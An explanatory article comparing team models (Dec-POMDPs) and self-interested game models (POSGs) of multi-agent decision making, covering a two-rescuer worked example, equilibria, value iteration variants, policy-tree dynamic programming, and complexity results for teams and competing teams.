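# Cooperative and self-interested models of multi-agent decision making

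## Team models, game models and where they part

A multi-agent decision model is a mathematical description of several decision makers, or agents, whose choices together determine what happens to each of them. Economists use such models to study firms and markets, engineers use them to coordinate sensors and vehicles, and AI researchers use them to plan for groups of robots and write game-playing programs. A team model gives every agent the same reward, and the modeller looks for the set of plans that maximizes it. In a self-interested model, each agent has its own reward, which may agree or conflict with the others'.

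Team models and game models share nearly all their mathematics. Both describe agents that act under uncertainty, see different things and often cannot talk to each other. The difference is that all agents in a team model have the same reward, so there is a best plan for the group, even if it is hard to find. In a game model, rewards can differ. A plan that suits one agent may then be bad for another, and "the best plan" no longer has a clear meaning.

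### The parts of a model

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, sets a problem that is small enough to do by hand and has most of the parts. A victim is behind the left or the right door, with equal chance. Each of two rescuers receives a private signal about where the victim is, and each signal is right with probability 0.8. The rescuers cannot compare signals, and each has to enter one door. If both enter the door with the victim they score 10, and if both enter the empty one they score −10. If they split up they score a penalty *p*, which Garrido-Merchán sets at −20 in one version and −2 in another. When the victim is on the left, the scores are these:

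| | Rescuer 2 enters left | Rescuer 2 enters right |
|---|---|---|
| Rescuer 1 enters left | 10 | *p* |
| Rescuer 1 enters right | *p* | −10 |

The rescuers are the agents. A state describes everything about the situation that can affect what happens next, and here the two states are victim left and victim right. The initial distribution gives the probability of each state at the start, which here is one half. Each agent has a set of actions (enter left, enter right), and a joint action consists of one action from each agent.

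Every agent also has a set of possible observations, here the two signals. The model must specify a probability for each combination of observations, because the agents' observations may be correlated. In the rescue problem the two signals err independently. If the victim is on the left, both signals point left with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and they disagree with probability 0.32. Both point right with probability 0.04, so even rescuers who could compare signals would sometimes both be wrong.

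A reward is a number that an agent receives, depending on the state and the joint action. It represents what the agent is trying to achieve. Because the reward depends on the joint action, a rescuer cannot work out the reward for entering the left door without some idea of what the other rescuer will do.

The rescuers act once, but most models run over many steps and also need transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after a given state and joint action. Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, give the example of robots searching the rooms of a house for a target such as a remote control. At each step a robot stays where it is or tries to move to a neighbouring room. Moving uses energy and can fail. A robot in the same room as the target detects it only with some probability. Detection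 earns a reward, and each step without detection may incur a penalty. The transition probabilities account for failed moves and can also account for a target that moves around.

An agent in such a task should base its actions on more than its latest observation. A robot that has already searched the kitchen twice has reason to go elsewhere, even if the kitchen looks the same as before. A policy is therefore a rule that specifies what an agent does after each history of observations and actions. In the rescue problem a history is a single signal, so each rescuer has four fixed policies: always enter left, always enter right, follow the signal, or do the opposite of the signal. A joint policy consists of one policy for each agent, so the two rescuers have sixteen joint policies.

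This scheme needs no separate component for communication, because a modeller can treat sending a message as an action and receiving one as an observation. Some researchers prefer to represent messages separately, but Seuken and Zilberstein (2005), in *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents*, prove that the two formulations are equally expressive for teams.

### One tuple and its special cases

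Together these parts make a partially observable stochastic game, or POSG. "Game" is the game theorist's word for any situation in which the result depends on several agents' choices, and it implies no hostility. "Stochastic" refers to the part that chance plays, and "partially observable" to the fact that the agents do not simply see the state. Garrido-Merchán writes the model as a tuple, that is, an ordered list of its parts:

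$$G = (N, S, \{A_i\}, \{O_i\}, T, Z, \{R_i\}, \gamma, b_0)$$

- $N$ is the set of agents and $S$ the set of states.
- $A_i$ is the set of actions of agent $i$, and $O_i$ the set of observations it can receive.
- $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that joint action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $Z(o \mid s', a)$ is the probability that the agents jointly receive the observations $o = (o_1, \dots, o_n)$ after joint action $a$ has led to $s'$.
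- $R_i(s, a)$ is the reward of agent $i$.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1.
- $b_0$ is the initial distribution over states.

Models with a fixed end also state the number of steps, called the horizon.

A policy $\pi_i$ maps each history of agent $i$ to an action, or to a probability for each action if the agent may randomise. The value of a joint policy $\pi$ to agent $i$ is the total reward the agent can expect from it:

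$$V_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_i(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, b_0, \pi\Big]$$

Team models and game models differ only in the reward. Agents in a team model share one reward, while each agent in a game model has its own, marked with a subscript. In both kinds of model, actions and observations have a subscript for each agent, but $T$, $Z$ and $b_0$ have none because all the agents live in one world.

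If the modeller sets $R_1 = R_2 = \dots = R_n = R$, then $V_1(\pi) = V_2(\pi) = \dots = V_n(\pi)$ for every joint policy $\pi$, so all the agents rank the joint policies in the same order. A POSG with equal rewards is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), the standard team model in planning research. The rescue problem is a Dec-POMDP. Equal rewards do not pool the agents' information, so each rescuer still has to choose a door based on the one signal they see.

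*Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026) defines a zero-sum game as one with two agents and $R_2 = -R_1$, so the rewards always add up to zero. Then $V_2(\pi) = -V_1(\pi)$, and any change of joint policy that helps one agent hurts the other by the same amount. The rescue problem would become zero-sum if a saboteur replaced the second rescuer and scored −10 whenever the first rescuer scored 10.

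The general POSG also covers agents whose rewards are neither equal nor opposite, but align for some outcomes and conflict for others. For example, two rescuers from rival companies may both want the victim found, while each wants the credit.

| Condition on the POSG | Name of the model | What it would mean in the rescue problem |
|---|---|---|
| Only one agent | POMDP | One rescuer with one signal |
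| Every agent observes the state | Stochastic game | Both rescuers can see where the victim is |
| All rewards equal | Dec-POMDP | The problem as stated |
| Two agents, opposite rewards | Zero-sum POSG | A rescuer and a saboteur |

The choice between these models is partly up to the modeller. The house search seems suited to a team model, and a modeller could give all the robots one shared reward. Oliehoek and colleagues give each robot its own reward because they study the task from the standpoint of a single robot. They leave the rooms, the moves and the chances of detection unchanged.

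An interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, represents one agent's decision problem. Its state includes the physical world and possible models of the other agents, with their beliefs and preferences. Seuken and Zilberstein note that it therefore also suits agents that do not cooperate.

### Best responses, equilibria and guarantees

Oliehoek and colleagues observe that once each agent has its own goal, optimality is no longer defined for the joint policy. Game theorists use other terms instead, and a small payoff matrix from *Deals Among Rational Agents* (Rosenschein and Genesereth, 1985) illustrates three of them. One agent picks a row and the other picks a column at the same time. In each cell, the row agent's payoff comes first.

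| | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| Row A | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Row B | 2, 5 | 0, 1 |

An agent's policy $\pi_i$ is a best response to the others' policies $\pi_{-i}$ if it maximises the agent's own value, $V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$. If the row agent picks row A, the column agent's best response is column B, which gives it a payoff of 2, while column A would give it 1.

A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Row A with column B is an equilibrium because switching would lower the row agent's payoff from 2 to 0, and the column agent's from 2 to 1.

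A maximin policy maximises agent $i$'s worst-case value, $\min_{\pi_{-i}} V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$. The row agent's maximin policy is row A, which always yields at least 2, while row B can yield 0.

The column agent's position shows how these terms differ. The column agent must predict the row agent's choice to find a best response, but not to find a maximin policy, though the cautious policy may earn it less. Each column alone guarantees it only 1. If it randomises and picks column A one time in five, it can expect 1.8 whatever the row agent does. If it trusts the row agent to pick row A, it can choose column B and get 2, but it would get only 1 if the row agent picked row B instead. A Nash equilibrium is a property of the joint policy, and an agent that knows only its own part has no guarantee that the others will play theirs.

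In zero-sum games the three ideas come together. *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* (2026) defines the value of such a game, for player 1, as

$$v^* = \max_{\pi_1} \min_{\pi_2} v_{\pi_1, \pi_2}(b)$$

where $b$ is the initial distribution. By von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, the most that player 1 can guarantee itself is also the least to which player 2 can hold it. If both players use maximin policies, each is therefore making a best response to the other, and the pair is a Nash equilibrium. The theorem applies to a zero-sum POSG that ends after a fixed number of steps, since one can in principle unroll it into a finite tree of moves in which each player remembers everything it has seen and done. It requires that the players may randomise. In a game that is not zero-sum the guarantee and the equilibrium can come apart, as they do for the column agent above.

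### Teams in economics, helpful agents in AI

The team model is older than the planning models, and it comes from economics. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, wanted a scientific analysis of organisations that drew on the theory of the firm, statistics, game theory and the theory of communication. The task was too big to take on at once, so Marschak began with "a particularly simple form of organization" and called it a team. Levenson (2011), in *The Economic Analysis of Teams*, quotes the definition from the book that Marschak and Roy Radner published in 1972, *Economic Theory of Teams*: "an organization the members of which have only common interests". (Other economists use the word more loosely. Levenson also quotes Bengt Holmström, for whom it was enough that the members' productive inputs were related, whether or not the members wanted the same thing.)

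A team's problem can be hard even when its members have common interests, because they know different things. Radner (2018), in an entry for *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, describes the members of a team as having common interests and beliefs, while they control different decisions and may base them on different information. This puts the theory of teams between the theory of a single decision maker and the theory of games. Common beliefs matter too, because members who start from different probabilities could disagree about the best plan even if they wanted the same result. A Dec-POMDP excludes that disagreement by giving all agents the same $b_0$, $T$ and $Z$.

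Ui (2008), in *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures*, notes that people in an organisation typically control different actions, have different information and pursue different goals. Marschak and Radner assumed common goals because they thought that some interesting features of organisations came mainly from differences in action and information. Ui regards this assumption as a technical requirement that keeps the mathematics manageable. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, points out that the standard team problem, with its common goal, has no conflict of interest and so no incentive problem, though the leaders of a real organisation often cannot monitor employees who have objectives of their own. By Ui's account, team theory saw only limited use for more than a decade, while the economics of organisations was dominated by principal-agent theory, which deals with incentives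 when one party hires another whose interests differ. Interest in teams then revived because some questions about organisations had no satisfactory answer in the principal-agent framework.

Control engineers also took up the team model. Ho and Chu (1972), in *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems*, credit Marschak with first formulating the problem. They distinguish static teams, in which what a member knows depends only on chance, from dynamic teams, in which it also depends on what other members have already done. This distinction matters for any problem with more than one step. The two rescuers are a static team, while two robots that share a reward and can see which rooms the other has searched are a dynamic one. Ho and Chu found that nobody had yet done substantial work on dynamic teams. Planning researchers came to the dynamic case separately. Daniel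 Bernstein and colleagues proposed the Dec-POMDP in 2000, and Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein (2004), in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, gave an algorithm for POSGs that finds an optimal solution when payoffs are shared.

AI researchers had adopted the assumption of common goals with less discussion. In the early 1980s, researchers in distributed AI, the study of several AI systems working on problems together, mostly studied how agents could divide up a task or avoid interfering with each other. Rosenschein and Genesereth complained in 1985 that virtually all of these researchers assumed the agents had identical or non-conflicting goals, and would pass on data and carry out whatever tasks others requested. They called this the "benevolent agent assumption". It is somewhat broader than the assumption behind a team model, since goals can differ without conflicting.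 Agents in a team model also help only when helping raises the common reward, whereas agents in many of these systems were simply designed to help.

Rosenschein and Genesereth dropped the assumption that agents share a goal, gave each agent its own payoffs, and let agents make binding promises to one another. In most of their examples, the agents' interests partly conflict. An automated secretary must arrange a meeting with another secretary while representing its owner's wishes. Military vehicles from two allied armies may meet with different goals, and even enemies may both prefer to avoid a fight for the moment. They thought that agents with a single goal might also gain from the change, because robots building a space station together could still disagree over details when fuel ran low or parts drifted off, and could then negotiate.

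Researchers still disagreed about this seven years later. In *What Your Computer Really Needs to Know, You Learned in Kindergarten*, a survey of distributed AI, Durfee (1992) writes that most researchers assumed benevolence because they began with a problem that the whole system had to solve. They therefore treated the agents as sharing a goal, often without saying so. In one well-known scheme, the contract net, an agent with a task it cannot do announces the task, collects bids from other agents and awards it to the most suitable bidder. The scheme generally assumes that any agent able and free to do the work will gladly take it.

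Durfee reports that some researchers called shared goals "artificial and contrived". They argued that nobody can instil common goals in autonomous agents, so cooperation has to arise among selfish ones. Defenders of shared goals replied that the agents are artificial anyway, so their builders can give them common goals. They added that even adversaries have common goals, as when two opposing sports teams both want a fair competition.

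The reply about builders holds when one builder, or several who agree, makes all the agents, but it does not apply to the two secretaries, who have different owners. The reply about sport is weaker because a team model requires the agents' reward functions to be equal. Two sides that both want a fair match still want opposite results, so their reward functions share a term but are not equal.

In a contrasting example from Durfee, specialists in marketing, design and manufacturing may share the goal of making a good and profitable car and still disagree about how to do it, because each interprets the goal with different knowledge and preferences. A POSG represents knowledge and preferences separately. If the specialists differ only in what they have observed, they have the same reward and are a team in Marschak and Radner's sense. If they differ in what they prefer, they have different rewards,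 even though they describe their goal in the same words.

Other researchers in Durfee's survey started with the individual agent and asked how it should act, given its goals, when it shares its world with others. Much of the dispute stems from this choice of starting point. An engineer who designs a whole system can write one reward for all of it, but an engineer who designs only one agent cannot choose the rewards of the unfamiliar agents it will meet.

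## What counts as a solution, and what it costs to find one

"Solve this model" can mean four different things, and each makes sense under a different assumption about the other agents.

If all the agents have the same reward and will carry out whatever plan they receive, the natural solution is the best joint policy. The usual solution when rewards differ is a Nash equilibrium, as in *Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods* (Becker and Sunberg, 2025).

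An equilibrium is a reasonable target if the other agents pursue their own rewards, choose well, and expect the same equilibrium. The last condition matters because a game can have many equilibria. If two players repeat a game indefinitely and care enough about the future, almost any pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than it could secure alone is the result of some equilibrium. As Garrido-Merchán remarks, we learn almost nothing from hearing that a learning program has reached an equilibrium until we know which one.

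A maximin policy suits an agent that faces an enemy, or one that knows nothing about the others and cannot afford a bad result.

An agent that can predict the others' behavior, at least with probabilities, can look for a best response to its beliefs, which turns the multi-agent problem into a single-agent one. Garrido-Merchán's example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The opponent plays tit-for-tat, copying the other player's previous move. The problem has two states because the future depends only on the opponent's next move and what the agent does from then on. If each round counts for 0.6 of the one before, the best policy is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, which is worth 5/(1 − 0.36)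 ≈ 7.81, compared with 3/(1 − 0.6) = 7.5 for steady cooperation. This method depends on accurate predictions, and it fails if the opponent is also learning, because the problem then changes while the agent is solving it.

### The rescuers as friends

In the rescue problem the signals are right with probability 0.8 and splitting up scores *p*. There are only sixteen joint policies, so one can simply work out the expected score of each:

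| Rescuer 1 \ Rescuer 2 | Always left | Always right | Follow signal | Opposite of signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0 | *p* | 3 + 0.5*p* | −3 + 0.5*p* |
| Always right | *p* | 0 | 3 + 0.5*p* | −3 + 0.5*p* |
| Follow signal | 3 + 0.5*p* | 3 + 0.5*p* | 6 + 0.32*p* | 0.68*p* |
| Opposite of signal | −3 + 0.5*p* | −3 + 0.5*p* | 0.68*p* | −6 + 0.32*p* |

If both follow their signals, the expected score adds up the cases in which both are right, both are wrong and they split up:

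$$0.64 \times 10 + 0.04 \times (-10) + 0.32\,p = 6 + 0.32\,p.$$

With *p* = −2 this comes to 5.36, the highest entry in the table. A planner who saw both signals and directed both rescuers would get 6.0. When the signals agree, the planner sends both rescuers to the door they indicate, which contributes 6.4 − 0.4 = 6.0. When they disagree, either door is equally likely to be right, so sending both rescuers to the same door contributes nothing on average.

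This planner would do just as well with one signal, since sending both rescuers wherever rescuer 1's signal points also yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6.0. The rescuers get 0.64 less than the planner because they split up 32% of the time and lose 2 each time, not because they lack evidence.

With *p* = −20, following the signals scores an average of 6 − 6.4 = −0.4. The rescuers do better to agree on a door beforehand and ignore their signals, which scores 0 on average. Each signal is right four times in five, but acting on them separately would split the rescuers up too often. The two strategies score the same when *p* = −18.75.

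The best joint policy can differ from an agent's best response to its belief about its partner, even when the agents are cooperative. Suppose *p* = −20 and rescuer 1 knows that its partner will ignore the signal, but not which door the partner has chosen. If the two doors are equally likely, always entering left is worth −10 to rescuer 1 and following the signal is worth −7. Rescuer 1 should then follow its signal, although no best joint policy includes that rule.

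### The rescuers as enemies

Now let the second rescuer be an enemy who wants the score to be as low as possible, with *p* = −2. The table of scores is the same as before, but the enemy picks the column for the opposite purpose:

| Rescuer 1's rule | Enemy always left | Enemy always right | Enemy follows signal | Enemy does the opposite | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0 | −2 | 2 | −4 | −4 |
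| Always right | −2 | 0 | 2 | −4 | −4 |
| Follow signal | 2 | 2 | 5.36 | −1.36 | −1.36 |
| Opposite of signal | −4 | −4 | −1.36 | −6.64 | −6.64 |

The lowest number in every row is in the column for doing the opposite, so the enemy should enter the door that its signal says is empty. Rescuer 1 should still follow its signal. They meet at the victim's door if rescuer 1's signal is right and the enemy's is wrong, which has probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. They meet at the empty door with the same probability and split up otherwise:

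$$0.16 \times 10 + 0.16 \times (-10) + 0.68 \times (-2) = -1.36.$$

Neither side can do better by changing its rule, so this is a Nash equilibrium as well as a pair of maximin policies. The first rescuer's rule is the same as with a friend, but its value has fallen from 5.36 to −1.36. With a penalty of *p* = −20, however, no pair of fixed rules is stable, and the two sides would have to randomise.

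### The step that changes in value iteration

Listing all the joint policies is hopeless for problems with many steps. If every agent observes the state, planners can use value iteration instead. It starts with a guess $V_i(s)$ at what each state is worth to agent $i$ and improves the guess in repeated sweeps. In each sweep it makes a table for every state, with one entry for each joint action:

$$Q_i(s,a) = R_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V_i(s').$$

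An entry is the immediate reward plus the discounted value, on the current guess, of wherever the joint action leads. Everything up to this point is the same for friends and enemies. The method must then reduce the table to one number, the new $V_i(s)$, and here the models part:

- For a team, the new value is the largest entry, $\max_a Q(s,a)$.
- For two enemies, it is the minimax value, $\max_{\pi_1} \min_{a_2} \sum_{a_1} \pi_1(a_1)\, Q_1(s,a_1,a_2)$, where $\pi_1$ gives a probability to each of agent 1's actions.
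- For any other mixture of interests, it is the payoff to agent $i$ in some Nash equilibrium of the table.

Garrido-Merchán gives an example with γ = 0.9 and two states that alternate whatever the agents do. In state 0, the row agent gets 1 if the two actions match and −1 otherwise. In state 1, its payoffs are 0 and 3 in the first row, and 2 and −1 in the second. If the column agent is an enemy, the two payoff tables have minimax values of 0 and 1, so V(0) = 0.9 V(1) and V(1) = 1 + 0.9 V(0), which gives V(0) ≈ 4.74. If the column agent instead shared the row agent's payoffs, the two agents would choose the largest entry in each table, 1 and 3, and V(0) would be about 19.47.

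Value iteration converges in both cases for the same reason. Suppose two guesses differ by at most *d* in any state. Since the tables discount future values by γ, their entries differ by at most γ*d*. A table's largest entry and its minimax value each change by no more than the entries do. Each sweep therefore multiplies the gap between any two guesses by at most γ, and all guesses converge to the same answer. Lloyd Shapley proved this for the two-player zero-sum case in 1953.

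A small change in a payoff table can cause a large change in an agent's equilibrium payoff. Suppose two agents get 3 and 1 if both choose A, 1 and 3 if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. Both matching pairs are equilibria, so the method needs a rule for choosing between them, such as taking the one with the larger total payoff. If the current guesses make A worth 3.01 and 1, the rule selects A. If the next sweep raises B to 1 and 3.02, the rule selects B, and the first agent's value drops from 3.01 to 1. A change of 0.02 in the table has moved that value by about 2, so the values from successive sweeps are not guaranteed to get closer together.

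The same difficulty affects Nash-Q, an algorithm by Junling Hu and Michael Wellman that learns from experience and uses an equilibrium at this step. Garrido-Merchán notes that its proof of convergence requires either that every table met during learning has an outcome that is best for everyone, or that every table has an equilibrium of the zero-sum kind. This more or less limits the guarantee to games between friends or between enemies. A better rule for choosing equilibria would not fully solve the problem. Martin Zinkevich and colleagues found pairs of games with identical tables $Q_i$ but different equilibria. Each game has only one equilibrium whose policies depend only on the current state, so no method that computes such policies from the tables alone can be right for both games.

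Michael Littman avoided the choice among equilibria. In *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (1994), Littman had introduced minimax-Q, a learning algorithm for two agents with directly opposed goals. Instead of computing the tables from a known model, it adjusts them after each step, using the reward received and the minimax value of the next state. Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, extended the idea to several agents by having the designer label each of the others a friend or a foe. The learner then assumes that its friends will help to maximise its own reward and that its foes will try to minimise it:

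$$V_i(s) = \max_{\pi} \min_{a_E} \sum_{a_F} \pi(a_F)\, Q_i(s, a_F, a_E).$$

Here $a_F$ is a joint action of agent $i$ and its friends, $\pi$ gives a probability to each such joint action, and $a_E$ is a joint action of its foes. The value is a maximum if all the other agents are friends and a minimax value if they are all foes, and it changes continuously with the agent's payoffs. The agent does not need to know the others' rewards.

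The labels determine the value an agent assigns to a situation, as the equilibrium did before, and the algorithm cannot check whether they are correct. In the example with A and B, the first agent values the situation at 3 if the designer labels the other agent a "friend" and at 0.75 if the label is "foe". The other agent is neither, but learning converges with either label.

### Planning backwards when nobody sees the state

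Value iteration over states does not work for agents that cannot see the state. A single agent can instead plan over its beliefs, the probabilities it assigns to each state given what it has observed. With several agents, as Becker and Sunberg explain, those probabilities depend on the other agents' policies, which the solver has not yet found. For example, a robot that finds a door open learns something about where the target went only if it knows whether another robot would have opened that door.

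Hansen and colleagues dealt with this by widening what an agent has beliefs about. In their algorithm a belief covers the state and also what the other agents will do from now on. They represent a plan as a policy tree, which has an action at its root and a branch for each observation that might follow, leading to the next action. The algorithm starts with plans for the last step and works backwards:

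1. For each agent, it builds every tree that is one step longer, by choosing a first action and attaching an existing tree to each possible observation.
2. It computes the value $v_j(s, q_{-i})$ of each new tree $j$, for every state $s$ and every combination $q_{-i}$ of the other agents' trees.
3. It deletes any tree that an agent can do without, and goes round the agents until it can delete no more.

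An agent can do without tree $j$ if some random choice among its other trees, with probabilities $p(k)$, is at least as good in every case:

$$\sum_{k \neq j} p(k)\, v_k(s, q_{-i}) \ge v_j(s, q_{-i}) \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } q_{-i}.$$

Deleting one agent's trees leaves the other agents fewer cases to consider, which may let them delete more of their own. Deleting a tree also rules out every longer plan that would have contained it. Hansen and colleagues proved that the result is the same as writing out the entire game and removing dominated policies one after another, a standard procedure in game theory. The algorithm does this without having to write out the game.

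In the rescue problem, the same algorithm works for both kinds of model if the signals are treated as the result of an opening step in which the agents decide nothing. With *p* = −2, a friendly rescuer is better off at the victim's door whatever its partner does, since 10 is more than −2 and −2 is more than −10. A rescuer who does the opposite of its signal gets there only one time in five, while a coin toss between "always left" and "always right" gets there half the time, so the algorithm deletes "opposite". An enemy's preference is reversed, so for an enemy the algorithm deletes "follow the signal". It keeps "always left" in both cases because it works backwards without knowing what the agents will believe when they reach this step, and "always left" is best for a friend who is certain that the victim is on the left and for an enemy who is certain that the victim is on the right.

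If the agents have the same rewards, the deletions always leave at least one best joint policy, so the solver finishes by choosing the pair of trees with the highest value at the initial distribution. If their rewards differ, the deletions leave a smaller game, and someone still has to find an equilibrium in it and explain why the agents should expect that one.

The test removes trees that are merely no better than the alternatives, and some equilibria may be lost with them. This does no harm in a zero-sum game, because any equilibrium of the smaller game is also an equilibrium of the original, and all equilibria have the same value. In other games, the agents may lose an equilibrium that both would have preferred. Hansen and colleagues considered deleting only trees that are strictly worse, but this can also remove too much. A plan may include a threat that would hurt the agent if it had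 to carry it out. If the threat works, the agent never does, so the plan as a whole is not strictly worse than the alternatives. But the algorithm builds plans from their last steps, so it would evaluate the threat on its own and delete it.

Hansen and colleagues tested the method on two network nodes that share a channel. At every step, each node decides whether to send a message. The messages collide if both send, and the team scores 1 for each message that gets through. With two actions and two observations, a node has 2 possible trees for one step, 8 for two, 128 for three and 32,768 for four. With two gigabytes of memory, a program that deleted no trees ran out after three steps, while the algorithm completed four and kept about 1% of the trees. The best plan scored 3.89 out of a possible 4 when both nodes started with a message to send. Deleting trees delays the growth but doesn't prevent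 it. For ten steps, there are 2¹⁰²³ possible trees, a 308-digit number.

### How hard team planning is

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the time or memory they need grows with the length of the input. They usually turn an optimisation problem into a yes-or-no question, such as whether any policy reaches a given score. P contains the questions a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. For a question in NP, a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take much longer. PSPACE allows any amount of time but only polynomial memory. EXP allows exponential time, and NEXP contains the questions for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem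 in it.

The complexity of the problem depends on how the model is written down. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) considers a Dec-POMDP whose transition probabilities, observation probabilities and rewards are listed in tables, and whose horizon is smaller than the number of states. It proves that deciding whether some joint policy has an expected total reward of at least a given threshold *K* is NEXP-complete for two or more agents. For a single agent, the problem is PSPACE-complete, or P-complete if the agent sees the state.

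The question belongs to NEXP because a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. The solution is a joint policy, which gives each agent an action for every history of its observations. With two possible observations and twenty steps, that means over a million entries per agent. The computer checks the policy by working through all the histories and adding up the expected reward.

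Bernstein and colleagues turned a tiling puzzle into a planning problem to show that no problem in NEXP is harder than this kind of planning. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles can cover a square board so that all neighbouring tiles match, given the tile types, the matching rules and the board's width. It is NEXP-complete because the number of squares can grow exponentially with the length of the input. For example, a board a million squares wide has a trillion squares, but its width takes only twenty binary digits to write.

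In the planning problem, each of two agents learns the position of one randomly chosen square and must name a tile for it. They lose heavily if they name different tiles for the same square, or mismatched tiles for neighbouring squares. Neither knows which square the other has, so to be safe both must answer from the same correct tiling of the whole board. They can avoid a loss exactly when such a tiling exists.

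The planning problem had to stay small, but recording both agents' positions in the state would require more states than the board has squares. The agents therefore receive their positions one digit at a time, and the state stores only one digit of each. The agents must then repeat their positions, and as they do, the process computes whether the squares are equal or adjacent. Because the agents do not know which digit of each position was stored, they cannot safely misreport their positions.

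P and NEXP are known to be different, so no algorithm solves all such team problems in polynomial time. If EXP and NEXP also differ, as complexity theorists believe, the worst cases take more than exponential time. The proof works even when the agents' combined observations reveal the state, so the difficulty comes from dividing the information among the agents rather than from a lack of it. If they could share every observation instantly, they would face a single-agent problem.

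The difficulty also depends on how much the agents remember. Goldsmith and Mundhenk showed in *Competition adds complexity* that the team question is only NP-complete if each agent must choose its action from its latest observation alone, which makes it no harder than the same question for one agent. Raphen Becker and colleagues found in 2004 that the problem also drops to NP-complete if each agent sees its own part of the world, no agent's actions affect another's part, and only the reward connects them.

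### Teams against teams

Goldsmith and Mundhenk then studied competition between two teams of *k* agents. Their input is a POSG, again with its functions in tables, and the number of steps equals the number of bits in the description. They asked whether agents 1 to *k* have policies that give each of them a positive expected reward, whatever policies the other *k* agents use. For teams of two or more, this problem is complete for NEXP^NP, the class of problems that a NEXP machine could solve if it also had an oracle that answers any NP question in one step.

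The machine guesses the first team's policies and builds them into the model, together with the full history of play. This makes the model exponentially larger, but the opposing team no longer needs any memory because each state contains the history. The machine then queries the oracle to determine whether the opposing team has a reply that leaves some member of the first team without a positive reward. This question is in NP, measured by the size of the enlarged model.

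The proof of hardness uses another tiling puzzle. The problem is to decide whether a first board can be tiled so that no correct tiling of a second board starts with the first board's last row. In the game, the first team tiles its board and scores 1. The second team can reduce that score to 0 only by correctly tiling the second board, starting with the first team's last row. The first team therefore has a positive expected score exactly when some tiling of the first board can't be continued on the second.

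Goldsmith and Mundhenk needed at least two members in each team and left the case of one against one open. Allen (2015), in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, explains that this is because the tiling test questions two agents separately, each about one square. A single player would know both squares and could invent two tiles that match.

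Allen did not settle the open case but found a related question that is NEXP^NP-complete for teams of any size, including one against one. It asks whether the first team has a strategy that can earn it a positive reward, and is sure to do so against any reply that also gives the second team a positive reward. This rules out opponents who hurt themselves just to harm the first team. The proof needed two players to question separately. Because both sides now want to avoid a loss, Allen could use one player from each side and penalise both if their tiles clashed.

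### Why two friends can be harder to plan for than two enemies

Roughly speaking, a teammate is easier to plan for than an opponent if both agents see the state, since the team then has an ordinary single-agent problem with a larger set of actions. When agents have private information, a teammate can be harder to plan for.

The comparison assumes perfect recall, which means that each player remembers all its own past observations and actions. It is simplest for a game written out as a tree. *Model-Free Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Partially Observable Markov Games with Perfect Recall* (2021) defines a tree-like game as one in which only a single history leads to each state. A player with perfect recall can then describe a randomised policy by a list of numbers, one for each sequence of its own moves, subject to simple linear conditions. If the two players' lists are *x* and *y*, the expected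 reward of the first player has the form

$$x^{\mathsf T} A\, y,$$

where the matrix $A$ contains the rewards and the probabilities of chance events.

Two friends maximise this expression over both *x* and *y*, while for two enemies the first player maximises over *x* and the second minimises over *y*. For each fixed reply *y*, the reward is linear in *x*. Against an enemy, the first player gets the lowest of these linear functions at each *x*, which together form a single hill. Linear programming can find the top in time polynomial in the size of the tree. With a friend, the team gets the highest of the linear functions at each *x*. The resulting surface bends upwards towards its corners, any of which may be a local peak, so a solver may have to compare a great many corners.

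The friendly rescuers with *p* = −20 are a small example of this problem. If both follow their signals, neither can improve on −0.4 by changing only its own rule, but they can get 0 by changing their rules together. This difficulty does not arise with an enemy, because nobody has to coordinate with it.

We can also understand the difference by treating a team as one player who forgets. A planner who chooses for both rescuers can't use what rescuer 1 saw when choosing for rescuer 2. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo proved in 1992, according to Garrido-Merchán, that a two-player zero-sum game can be solved in time polynomial in the size of its game tree if the players have perfect recall. Without perfect recall, even deciding whether a player can guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard.

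A fair comparison must use the same question and the same description of the game for both pairs. Here the question is whether the first player, or the team, can reach a given expected reward, and the enemies may randomise:

| How the game is written down | Two friends | Two enemies with perfect recall |
|---|---|---|
| Tables, both see the state, fixed number of steps | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
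| Full tree, private observations | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Tables, private observations, fewer steps than states | NEXP-complete | Exponential time is enough |

The NP-complete entry comes from a 1982 proof by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis that even a simple decision problem for two separately informed decision makers is this hard. The last entry for enemies follows from the one above it because a solver can unfold the tables into a tree, which may be exponentially larger, and then use linear programming. Unfolding helps two friends less because they still face an NP-complete problem on the larger tree.

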